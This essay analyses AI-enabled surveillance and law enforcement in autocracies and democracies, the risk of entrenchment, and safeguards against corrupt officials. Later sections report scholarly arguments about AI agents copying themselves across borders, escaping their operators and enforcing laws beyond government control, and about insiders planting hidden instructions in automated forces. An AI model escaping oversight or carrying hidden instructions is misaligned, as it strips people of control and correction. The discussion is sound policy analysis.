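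Breaches of Iran's hijab law were easy for cameras to detect because they were visible and common. Yet women went on defying the law in public. In 2024 parliament passed a harsher law, but the country's top security council held it back, presumably because it feared more unrest. Iran could detect far more breaches than it dared to punish, so it did not fully enforce the law even with near-perfect detection. Individual women were still in danger, since the police could single out any of them at any time.

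In January 2026 millions of people joined protests across all 31 of Iran's provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived "not through technological control but through extreme violence", including the use of live ammunition and foreign militias. They say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, though estimates differ widely.

An MIT economist suggests in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that autocracies may come to look less violent as technology helps them suppress unrest before it starts. Iran had some of that technology and still needed soldiers to put down the uprising. But its cameras were there to enforce a dress code, so the uprising was a poor test of whether a system like Moscow's, which targets known organisers, would have prevented it.

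### China: blank sheets of paper

During the pandemic, the health codes that officials in Henan used against bank customers controlled where nearly everyone in urban China could go. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Within days people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. They held up blank sheets of paper, which broke no rule about forbidden words but whose meaning everybody understood.

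The surveillance system did not prevent the White Paper protests, and it may have helped cause them. A local official who cheats some villagers creates a local grievance, but the health codes and lockdowns gave hundreds of millions of people the same grievance at the same time. On 7 December the government announced its widest easing of the rules since the pandemic began, which fits Ulysses Grant's view that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get bad laws repealed. The protests were only one reason for the easing. The economy was also suffering, and the virus was already spreading faster than officials could contain it.

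The technology was more useful to the government afterwards. Police traced some of the protesters, partly through their phones, and detained or pressured them. People had got rid of the rule they hated, but the surveillance system stayed in place. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for this pattern, in which the authorities tighten control until people revolt, then suddenly loosen it and pursue the protesters.

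### Why rare dissenters are hard to find

Anastasopoulos and Lian think such swings are unavoidable, because any cut-off a ruler sets for who counts as dangerous will lead the system to harass innocent people, who may become new enemies, or to miss real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and it is worst when opponents are rare.

Suppose a state scans a million people, 100 of whom are real threats, with a system that catches 99 per cent of threats and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It will catch 99 of the threats, but it will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless people. If police investigate everyone flagged, about 99 in every 100 will be harmless.

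The result is very different if the system looks for something that 10 per cent of people do, such as watching banned foreign news.

| | One in 10,000 is a threat | One in ten commits the act |
|---|---|---|
| People the state is looking for | 100 | 100,000 |
| Correct flags | 99 | 99,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,999 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1% | 92% |

The dilemma is therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI can pick out future revolutionaries from a whole population. It applies much less to automated enforcement of ordinary laws, because acts such as speeding, going bareheaded where the law forbids it and using unlicensed software are common. Most fears about perfect enforcement concern such acts. The dilemma also doesn't protect known critics, because AI works well when the state already has a suspect, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept.

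The dilemma also assumes that false positives create problems for the government. In many places they do, because the families and friends of wrongly accused people get angry. In Xinjiang the authorities seem to have treated false positives as acceptable. Locking up all 10,098 people on the first list would put about 1 per cent of the population in detention, and some governments have done far worse.

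### What people hide from rulers

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for hiding what you want because saying it is dangerous. It helps explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the governments that fell.

Suppose 100 people in a town hate the government, and each will protest once enough others do. The first will protest alone, the second needs one other protester, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 end up protesting. But if the second person were slightly more cautious and needed two others, the first would protest alone. The two towns are almost identical, and beforehand nearly everyone in both tells the authorities they are happy.

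Surveillance can stop this kind of chain reaction by making people more cautious or by removing the first person to act. But the ruler still can't tell which of the two towns he governs. The Diplomat (2021) argues that even with its technology, China's government is no better able to know how many protesters would set off a revolution than East Germany's was in 1989. Fear may make its information worse, because some people who seem loyal under surveillance are only frightened, and a ruler who believes them can be surprised by a revolt.

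*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, some of whom first read a reminder that the government can see what they do online. The reminder made them 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse to answer sensitive questions, such as whether protesting for political change is justified, but had no effect on a harmless question about working hours. Nearly all of the effect came from people who followed foreign media, whose refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Telling people about encryption did not make them more open.

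These are refusals in a survey, not missed protests, but they matter for resistance to unjust laws. People who follow foreign news are more likely to have seen a better law working elsewhere, and if they stop talking, their neighbours may never hear about it. Karpa also concludes that opinion polls in such countries will overstate support for the government.

Xu takes nearly the opposite view of what rulers learn, arguing that digital surveillance solves the problem Kuran described because messages and movements reveal what people won't tell an official. The two views can be reconciled, since police can learn from someone's messages that they are organising a protest, and arrest them, without knowing how many silent neighbours would have joined. This works while there are only a few organisers, but after the fire in Ürümqi, people in many cities were ready to start protests on the same night.

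### Do better models change this?

Nearly all the measured effects come from older technology. Xu's data end in 2017 and Beraja and colleagues' data end in 2020, before governments could buy language models that read and summarise private messages at almost no cost. Anastasopoulos and Lian call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach" even with better AI, but their arithmetic doesn't support a claim that strong.

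If the system in the first example were 99.99 per cent accurate, it would catch practically all 100 threats and flag only about 100 innocent people, so half of its flags would be correct. As a rule of thumb, at least half of a good system's flags are correct if it raises no more false alarms than there are people it seeks. A state could also run a second check on the 10,098 people the original system flagged. If that check were also 99 per cent accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the original system's, it would leave 98 real threats and about 100 innocent people. AI agents can now do much of this checking, although two models that read the same file will probably make some of the same mistakes.

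Better models should also be harder to evade. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect citizens to keep evading detection by inventing slang, which defeats a filter that looks for listed words. A modern language model can often work out new slang from the conversation around it. It has more trouble with people who leave their phones at home. It also can't detect a decision to protest before anyone has made it, and many of those who protested in November 2022 presumably didn't know a week earlier that they would.

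Some of the limits on surveillance in these cases had little to do with accuracy. Iran's police could already see the women they chose not to punish. A more capable model trained on local officials' doctored reports will still learn the falsehoods in them.

Better AI may make the most difference in countries that lack China's large network of neighbourhood agents. *The Sentinel State* (The Diplomat, 2024) argues that China's system is formidable because it combines Communist Party organisation with technology, and that a government which buys only the equipment won't get the same results. Carrozza and colleagues worry more about such buyers, because surveillance packages already give aspiring autocrats a shortcut to powers that China took decades to build. AI agents could shorten the route further by doing the paperwork that neighbourhood agents do in China and telling a small police force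 which homes to visit, though officers would still have to make the visits.

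## Could the effect become permanent?

Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that anyone can remove the people in power or repeal their laws. It comes in degrees. An unjust law that lasts sixty years instead of ten does far more harm, but people eventually repeal it. Some writers on AI make the much stronger claim that a ruler or a set of laws could become almost impossible to remove.

### How long an unjust law lasts

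If every law of some kind has the same chance r of repeal each year, half of them will be gone after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − r) years.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Median life | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 8% |
| 1% | 69 years | 61% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 95% |

Suppose automated enforcement broke up the groups that campaign against an unjust law, and this cut the yearly chance of repeal from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The law would still be temporary, but most adults living under it would probably die before it ended.

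Ordinary laws can last a century without any help from technology. Of the policies that narrowly passed in American state referendums, just under 80 per cent were still in place a hundred years later. The most likely reason is that people lose interest once a vote is over. A law's age is therefore poor evidence of entrenchment. Better evidence would be that people who want to repeal it have become less able to do so. Strict enforcement might even help them, since regular fines would keep voters interested.

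If the yearly chance of repeal stays constant and above zero, the law is certain to be repealed eventually. A law has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly chance of repeal keeps falling, and falls fast enough that the chances for all future years add up to a finite total. If the chance starts at 5 per cent and halves at the end of each decade, the law has about a 36 per cent chance of never being repealed.

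For the effect to become permanent, opponents would have to grow weaker every decade, and rulers could never become less attached to the law. A crisis could also undo the opponents' decline. If a war or depression once a century gave reformers a 20 per cent chance of repealing the law, they would more likely than not succeed within four centuries, however secure the law was in normal years.

### How control of enforcement can feed on itself

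The chance of repeal could keep falling if officials used their control of enforcement to gain more control. In the imaginary town with a million recorded breaches, it might happen like this:

1. The mayor's prosecutors charge the most effective critics with breaches they did commit. Some of them lose money or jobs and leave politics.
2. With fewer opponents on the council, the mayor's party can change the rules. It might bar anyone with unpaid fines from standing for office, or let the mayor appoint the person who audits the enforcement log.
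3. The new rules widen the mayor's control, for example by adding bank records to the system or keeping breaches on file for ten years instead of two.
4. The mayor goes back to the first step with more evidence against a smaller opposition.

Something like this happened in Russia without AI. In 2017 a court convicted the opposition leader Alexei Navalny of embezzlement, although the European Court of Human Rights had found his earlier trial on the same charges unfair. The conviction kept him out of the 2018 presidential election. In 2020 the government changed the constitution so that Vladimir Putin could run again. In 2021 it barred people involved with "extremist" organisations from standing for parliament, and a court labelled Navalny's organisations extremist the same month. Putin was already dominant before the prosecution, which probably made the later changes easier but didn't cause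 them by itself.

The process can also weaken with each round. Suppose the opposition loses 4 percentage points of the vote in the first round, and in each later round loses half as much as in the one before. Its total loss approaches 8 points, which a popular challenger could make up. If it loses 4 points in every round instead, its share of the vote eventually falls to zero.

### Where the loop can break

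An election can stop the mayor's party from changing the rules, as long as strong candidates can still run and officials count the votes honestly. Poland's governing party spent eight years putting its allies in charge of courts and the public broadcaster. Researchers also found that someone had used spyware to hack the phone of the opposition's 2019 campaign manager. The party still lost its majority in October 2023. Its successors then struggled to change the courts, and some of the earlier rules stayed in place, because presidents allied with the old governing party could veto their bills.

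Courts can throw out the prosecutions or, later, strike down the new rules. They are less useful once the ruler chooses the judges, so they work best in the first few rounds.

Federalism helps when a different level of government can investigate whoever controls the system. Federal prosecutors convicted the Chicago official who sold his influence over the city's cameras, and no mayor could have stopped them. But splitting a system among many agencies isn't enough. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented AI systems can contribute to authoritarian practices just as centralised ones do, and that they escape oversight because they are decentralised. If fifty police departments share one search tool, each may assume someone else is checking it.

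Rival elites, such as generals, party bosses and rich business owners, have money and followers of their own, and they may turn on a ruler who threatens them. A complete record of lawbreaking weakens this check on the ruler because it includes their own offences. A business owner who could be prosecuted for ten years of minor tax errors has a good reason to stay out of politics.

How well foreign pressure works depends on what the government needs from abroad. Sanctions hurt apartheid South Africa because its economy relied on trade and foreign loans. A judgment from the European Court of Human Rights did not change Russia's use of facial recognition, because Russia had already left the court's system.

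### A state that no longer needs its citizens

These checks exist partly because rulers need other people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this need bit by bit, without any machine seizing power. Their account of the state is the part of the paper most relevant to law enforcement.

Governments have historically depended on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence did much to make states serve their people. A ruler who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. If AI systems produce most of the income that the state taxes, staff its police and decide its cases, those reasons weaken, even if elections continue.

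If machines had dug South Africa's gold, strikes by black workers would have done the apartheid government little harm, and employers would have had less reason to press for repeal of the pass laws.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might have less crime, less low-level corruption and better public services. Citizens could therefore be fairly content while losing the ability to object to anything. If the government supported people who had lost their jobs, it would also gain economic power over them, and an official could threaten a critic's entire income.

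Kulveit and colleagues draw their main present-day evidence from rentier states, countries that live on income such as oil revenue and therefore need their taxpayers less. Rulers of such countries can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is useful but not decisive. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly, since most of them do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a government with little need for its people would lose less by taking their votes away.

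*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technology will advance without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If millions of people lost their jobs long before machines could run the police, they would still have votes and could make a country very hard to govern. People are therefore much safer if AI threatens their wages before, rather than after, it can replace the police.

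This argument is a forecast. Governments' dependence on their citizens is well documented, but no modern government has yet stopped needing most of them, so nobody has seen what would follow.

### A constitution that machines enforce

The strongest claims about permanence concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Like Tokson, they expect that a dictator with automated police and officials would need far fewer human supporters. He could also save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing his AI workforce with copies of it, so that the workforce stayed loyal.

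MacAskill develops the idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), drawing on *AGI and Lock-In* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of society locked in if its long-run future was notably uncertain before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards. It can still change, but only within a much smaller range.

In this method, a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution trains an AGI to understand the text and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The power then designs all military and police machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that don't. Copies of the AGI are kept in several places, so that it survives if one is destroyed. From time to time, the government reloads the original to check whether the working copies have drifted. MacAskill compares consulting the original to asking James Madison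 what the US Constitution means instead of asking the Supreme Court.

An AGI that kept to the original understanding of a law would block a common way for laws to improve. American courts once accepted segregated schools under a constitutional text that later courts used to forbid them. Such an AGI would have gone on accepting them. Lock-in isn't always bad, since the same method could preserve a ban on torture, but it would preserve mistakes just as reliably.

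MacAskill doesn't think rulers need all of this technology at the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It resembles the loop in the imaginary town, except that each round keeps the rulers secure for longer.

Even this might not last for ever. Suppose the rulers have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, the first stage lasts about ten years, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. They will probably have fallen by the end of the fourteenth stage. But that stage doesn't begin for about 80,000 years, so the difference between very long and permanent rule would hardly matter to anyone living under them.

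In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "forever", arguing that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. His more practical objection is that MacAskill's own remedies include a central power strong enough to stop change for a while. A ruler who captured that power could keep blocking change.

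All of this assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend and verify that it keeps them. It also assumes that no foreign power can defeat the system, and that its builders can foresee enough of the future to write rules for it. Current models can follow a written set of principles fairly well, but that is weak evidence that an AI could enforce a constitution unchanged for centuries. MacAskill himself says he isn't confident that such events will happen, only that they are likely enough to take seriously.

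### Rulers who die

Andrea Kendall-Taylor concludes in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to a change of regime. She and Erica Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and found that the regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of cases. When dictators left in other ways, such as through coups or civil wars, the figure was 43 per cent. In Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, they report coups in only 6 per cent of the years when a leader died in office, against 32 per cent when leaders left by other means.

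Regimes built around one person are somewhat more fragile, but they too survive the leader's death about 80 per cent of the time, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). A dictator who dies of natural causes in office is usually one whom nobody managed to overthrow, so his regime was probably strong to begin with. These comparisons therefore don't show that a leader's death makes a regime stable.

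A regime can survive while its laws change, though. After Stalin died in 1953, the Communist Party stayed in power, but his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. MacAskill imagines Stalin preventing this by training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the police, the army and the Politburo with copies of it. The deaths of dictators have done less to end dictatorships than to let new leaders drop old policies, and copies like these would prevent such changes.

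### Rulers who believe their own data

A ruler with total control of enforcement can still make disastrous decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this happens. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore appoints people for their loyalty rather than their competence. They give him worse advice, and nobody who knows better can stop a bad decision.

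Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can make this worse. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized* quotes their claim that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". For example, a system trained on what frightened people say in public may report that everyone supports the government.

MacAskill expects the opposite, because advanced AI could predict events better than any human adviser and help leaders avoid mistakes. Which of them is right probably depends on whether the ruler wants honest answers. He could use a model to find out that his harvest figures are false, but he might prefer the official who tells him they are true.

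The bad decisions that deluded autocrats make don't always bring their governments down, either. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and his party still governs China.

### Rulers who depend on their engineers

A ruler with an automated police force would no longer depend on thousands of officers, but he would depend on the people who build and update it. A few engineers could turn the force against him, which once would have taken a mutiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders could insert hidden instructions, and that hackers or foreign enemies could take over an automated army.

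A ruler couldn't solve this problem by freezing the software, because attackers would soon have newer and better models than his. He would need updates, and each one would be another chance for sabotage. This is one of the stronger reasons to doubt that an AI-backed regime would be stable, at least while the technology is improving quickly. But engineers who overthrew the ruler this way would inherit the same enforcement system, and they might keep every unjust law.

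### Machines that no ruler can punish

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) makes the most direct case that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents can copy themselves and move across borders, so a security service can't easily contain them. A state controls its people partly by threatening them with prison, but it can't imprison a program or frighten it into confessing. It also can't count on an agent's devotion to the nation or the Party, because a machine can only simulate loyalty.

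Veitch adds an economic reason. Many autocracies rely on growth to keep their people satisfied, and AI is supposed to produce growth by reducing the need for workers. A government could end up with machines it can't control and many unemployed, angry citizens.

The loyalty argument seems to me a weak reason for rulers to worry, because simulated loyalty would be enough if the machine reliably obeyed.

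A government can retrain or switch off a program, so it doesn't need to threaten it, and a machine that feels no fear is also immune to bribes. Veitch's point about control is stronger, but it applies only to agents autonomous enough to escape their operators, which ordinary cameras and fine-processing software are not.

Veitch doesn't expect democracies to do better, because he thinks autonomous AI will escape their laws as well. So even if he is right that dictators will lose control, their citizens might not gain it. If AI agents went on enforcing a law after the government had lost control of them, repealing the law would not be enough to stop the fines.

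## Which safeguards would hold if the officials in charge were corrupt?

Many safeguards on police technology work only if officials want them to. If a department requires officers to give a reason for each database search, it can catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest officer can enter a made-up reason. A safeguard against corruption has to work even when the officials in charge try to defeat it.

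*Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2021) starts from the assumption that the officials in charge are corrupt. Ferguson, a law professor, observes that American police have mostly been free to buy and use new surveillance tools because legislators trusted their expertise. Some campaigners want to ban the tools because they expect police to use them against the weak whatever the rules are. Other reformers prefer audits and written policies. Ferguson thinks that trusting the police has failed and that audits alone don't change who holds power, but he would still allow some of the technology.

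In his "tyrant test", he assumes that officials will abuse any new power and requires whoever proposes a tool to show that enough checks are in place. An elected body would have to authorise the tool by law. The police would have to publish their rules and submit to audits, and a judge would have to approve individual searches. People could sue over violations, and community bodies would have real authority over the programme. Some material, such as private papers on a home computer, could be off limits even with a warrant.

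Ferguson's model is the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches. The framers remembered British customs officers whose warrants let them search almost anywhere, and they distrusted legislators and judges as well as officers. Ferguson therefore wants several institutions to check police power. He accepts that these checks would slow the police down and that opponents of a tool would use them to obstruct it. He also concedes that people who want a ban could object that the police would keep most of their power.

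A corrupt government could pass Ferguson's test on paper by appointing friendly auditors and judges. It therefore helps to ask whether each proposal would restrain the mayor of the imaginary town, who has 200 critics and a log of a million breaches a year, and can prosecute 5,000 of them.

### Keeping some of the work slow

Hartzog and colleagues think governments should conserve inefficiency. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that an agency that automates one stage keep a proportionate amount of human work or unpredictability in the others. If cameras detect every car that runs a red light, for example, people might decide which drivers to fine. Legislators wrote many laws expecting some leniency, and people are better than machines at judging context.

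This protects drivers from an over-strict machine, but it could help the mayor. The town already detects violations quickly and punishes them slowly, which lets the mayor choose whom to prosecute.

The town would be safer from a corrupt mayor if it made its surveillance less efficient. Suppose its cameras recorded only a random one in 200 breaches. The town would still have 5,000 cases a year, as many as it can prosecute, so it would punish as many breaches as before. But officials could no longer pick those cases from a million. A resident who commits 20 breaches a year would have about a 10 per cent chance of having any on file, so the mayor would have evidence against about 19 critics instead of all 200. The main drawback would be in serious cases, where the cameras might not have recorded the car that detectives needed to find.

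The mayor's obvious response would be to leave the cameras recording all the time or point them at the streets around the opposition's offices, so outsiders would have to be able to inspect the equipment.

Ohm and Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency*, collect cases in which engineers deliberately slowed a system down. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds and reduces the advantage of high-speed traders. An iPhone makes its user wait longer after each wrong passcode, which delays the owner by a few seconds but stops a thief who needs thousands of guesses.

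A police database could work in a similar way. If each search took an hour, a detective could look up three suspects in three hours, but looking up all 50,000 residents one at a time would take more than five years. The delay would prevent trawling through the whole population, but it would do little to protect people the controller already dislikes. The mayor could still look up all 200 critics in just over eight days. The controller could also copy the data to a faster machine, which is a reason to build the delay into hardware, as IEX did, where tampering is easier to see.

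### Limiting what police may look for

Tokson suggests letting police search stored video only after someone has reported a crime, and only for footage of places or people obviously connected to it. Courts would oversee these searches under a looser standard than a normal warrant requires. Legislatures or courts could also limit the searches to serious crimes and forbid the AI from generating its own crime reports. He would bar police robots from ever using deadly force to defend themselves, and let civilian boards decide which crimes AI may police.

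The ban on machine-generated reports is probably the most important of these safeguards against a corrupt official, because warrants protect people only if the police need a reason before they look. A judge who considers a warrant checks whether there is good reason to suspect this person, not why the police chose them. If everyone in a town has a breach on file, even an honest judge could approve every request the mayor made.

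Ferguson would apply the same principle to licence-plate databases. Before searching one, officers investigating a bank robbery would have to show that it was likely to contain a record of the getaway car. He admits that this would rule out nearly all general surveillance.

A strict version would also abolish speed and seatbelt cameras, because they look for minor offences that nobody has reported. The evidence suggests that speed cameras prevent crashes, so abolishing them would probably lead to more deaths. A legislature could make an exception for cameras that photograph only suspected offenders and delete everything else, if the penalties were too small for officials to use against their opponents.

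The mayor could get around Tokson's rules by asking a friend to report a crime. Limiting searches to serious crimes might not help either, because almost anyone's list of serious crimes would include bank fraud, the charge against New York's attorney general, Letitia James. The grand juries that declined to re-indict her were a better safeguard, since the government hadn't chosen their members for loyalty.

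Fallon's *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* describes a larger gap in current American law, under which using a technology that reveals only illegal conduct does not count as a search. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2005 about a police dog that sniffed a car for drugs. Fallon imagines a sensor that could detect contraband in a bedroom drawer and nothing else in the room. Police would need no warrant to use it, so the Fourth Amendment would restrain the technology less as it became more precise.

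Fallon concludes that procedural rules are not enough and that the Constitution should protect some lawbreaking, because law develops partly in response to it. Like the proposed right to violate the law, this protection depends on who decides which offences deserve it, and a corrupt government would want its own people to decide.

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known limits on a single technology. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

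- finding missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and human trafficking
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

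This leaves few additional serious crimes unsolved, because the exceptions cover most of them. But a dishonest government could also exploit the exceptions. It could call a demonstration a terrorist threat, or assign the job to its security service, since the Act exempts systems used only for national security. It could also wait until the demonstration was over and search the recordings under much looser rules.

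Hungary tested the EU AI Act's limits on face recognition almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended, although the penalty was only a fine. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act. Huge crowds marched through Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not pursue participants. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the Act did.

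### What American courts decided in 2026

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6-3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location, however small the sample. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had asked Google about every phone within 150 metres of the building. Google's records logged a phone's position about every two minutes, and the government argued that obtaining such a short stretch of data did not count as a search. The ruling does not ban police from getting the data, as Macdonald (2026) explains in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*.

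Lower courts disagree about whether the same reasoning covers licence-plate readers. In January a federal court upheld a citywide programme in Norfolk, Virginia, a decision that Parsi criticises in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*. In October Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy who had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned a month of records, with more than fifty sightings in several states. According to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), this was the first US ruling that a search of Flock's plate-reader system had violated the Fourth Amendment.

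In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow it. He said the cameras provide only "a snapshot of the suspect's location" and that courts shouldn't speculate about what Flock might do in future (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent cases as a sign that warrantless plate searches are unconstitutional. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, reported in October that courts had almost uniformly ruled the other way. Most rulings so far favour the police. But *Chatrie* weakens the argument that a few sightings are too little to matter, so higher courts may agree with Hill. They could also treat phone tracking and plate cameras differently, because a phone goes into its owner's home, while the cameras record cars on public roads.

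Even if Hill's view prevailed completely, it would give limited protection from a corrupt official. A court that finds a search illegal usually excludes the evidence from trial, which helps only people whom the state prosecutes. A mayor who finds out where a critic spends the night can threaten to tell the critic's family without ever going to court. Ferguson's right to sue would cover this case, but only if the critic knew about the search. A law could require the police to notify people some months after looking them up, or later if a judge agreed that the investigation was still active.

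### Deleting the data

State legislatures have concentrated on how long police can keep license plate records and who they can share them with. At least 28 states have laws on plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*, which lists new laws in two states in 2025 and six in 2026. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required police to delete scans after 21 days and has forbidden using them for immigration enforcement.

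Vermont has gone further and will ban license plate readers, according to The Manchester Journal's *Manchester weighs Flock camera alternatives ahead of Vermont ban* (2026). Wyoming has no law on them, but a committee agreed in December to sponsor a bill with strict limits, Hall's *Lawmakers aim to protect privacy, limit license plate readers like Flock cameras* (2026) reports. A California bill would have limited how long police keep the data, how they access it and with whom they share it, according to CalMatters' *'Don't Flock me'* (2026). The bill failed, which was the legislature's fifth failure to regulate the cameras by the count in CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

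Flock announced a seven-day limit in August, according to *Flock Safety Unveils New Privacy, Audit Controls for ALPR System* (2026), but a company can reverse its own policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

If the imaginary town applied some of these limits to its log, the mayor would have far fewer breaches to choose from. The figures are based on the assumption that each resident commits 20 breaches a year at random times.

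| How long the town keeps a breach on file | Average breaches on file per resident | Residents with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days (Flock's policy) | 0.4 | 32% |
| 21 days (Connecticut) | 1.2 | 68% |
| 60 days (California Highway Patrol) | 3.3 | 96% |
| 150 days (Arkansas) | 8.2 | Nearly all |
| Two years (the town's original rule) | 40 | All |

Deleting scans quickly stops the mayor from looking up a new critic's past, but the mayor can still watch known critics and act within the week. It also means that some victims will report crimes after the evidence has been deleted. Search logs need a different rule from scans, because if the town deletes its record of who searched for what, it destroys the evidence of its own officials' misconduct.

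Someone also has to enforce the rules on deleting data. Weidmayer (2026), in *'Near impossible' to prosecute license plate reader company*, reports that Leonardo, an international company valued at $40 billion, had probably broken Maine's 21-day limit on keeping license plate data, but the local district attorney doubted that a prosecution was feasible. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company or a police department has kept a copy of the data.

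### Smaller penalties and laws that expire

Becker's theory implies that fines should fall as detection rises. A legislature could make this automatic by deciding what an average breach should cost, E, and setting the fine at

f = E/p

where p is the share of breaches that the authorities detect. If E is $2, the fine is $200 when they detect 1 per cent of breaches, $10 when they detect 20 per cent, and $2 when they detect all of them.

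Because p measures detection and not punishment, a prosecuted critic owes $2. The town detects every breach but punishes only one in 200, so a formula based on punishment would raise the fine to $400 and reward the mayor for being selective. With a $2 fine, the town could deter speeding only by fining everyone it catches, which would take away the mayor's choice.

The drawback would be more speeding if the town went on punishing few people, or if wealthy drivers were willing to pay a small fine in order to speed. Fresno's experiment with water meters is somewhat reassuring, since smaller fines made little difference there.

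The mayor could defeat the formula by falsely claiming to catch only 1 per cent of breaches, which would bring back the $200 fine. To prevent this, an outside body would have to measure the detection rate, p. The mayor could also have critics charged with offences that carry prison, or have them arrested for minor offences and their cars searched. A legislature that wanted small penalties to protect people would have to ban arrests for offences that carry only a fine.

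An expiry date limits the law itself by requiring supporters to win a majority to keep it, whereas opponents would normally need a majority to repeal it. Suppose a law comes up for renewal every ten years and has a one-in-five chance of failing each time. It has about an even chance of lasting more than thirty years, compared with 74 per cent for a law that has a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year.

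The US Congress renewed Section 702, a major foreign surveillance power, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But in March 2020 it let a power to collect business records lapse because the two houses and the president couldn't agree. Gridlock usually keeps old laws in force, but this power was due to expire unless it was renewed.

Expiry dates on laws do little against a ruler with a loyal legislative majority, who can quickly renew them all. They can also cause good laws to lapse, so it would be reckless to set one for the law against murder. They suit enforcement powers and minor offences better, because a temporary lapse there would do less harm.

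### Watching the officials

A corrupt official can hide favouritism by editing the log. Engineers can make this detectable with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a record and that changes if the record does. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who deletes an old entry has to recalculate all the later hashes. If a court, a newspaper and an opposition party each save the latest hash every evening, the altered log won't match the hashes they saved.

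This proves only that nobody has changed the log since that evening. If the system never recorded a breach because the mayor's friend was on an exemption list, the check can't reveal it. To find such omissions, auditors could set up their own camera at a junction for a day and compare its footage with the log.

Once the log is reliable, fairly simple statistics can expose selective enforcement. If the town chose its cases at random, the 200 critics would have about a one in 20,000 chance of facing 40 or more cases, twice their expected share. Fifty friends of the mayor would have about a one in 150 chance of facing none in one year, and about a one in 22,000 chance of facing none over two years.

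A mayor who prosecuted only the 20 most effective critics, once each, would still pass this test, because chance predicts 20 cases for the critics as a group. The auditor would have to examine those 20 people separately to see that chance predicts only about two cases among them.

Each time the town prosecutes someone, it could publish how many other people committed the same breach and went free, but give their names only to the auditor. Publishing the names would let any blackmailer do what the mayor does. The legislature could also give defendants anonymised comparisons to support a claim of selective prosecution. These measures would let few crimes go unpunished, though offenders could learn which laws the town seldom enforces.

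Outsiders also need to know which systems exist. *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security published an inventory of more than 200 AI uses in January 2026, at least 23 of them involving face recognition or other biometrics. Journalists and legislators can use a list like this to decide what to ask about, though it doesn't reveal abuse.

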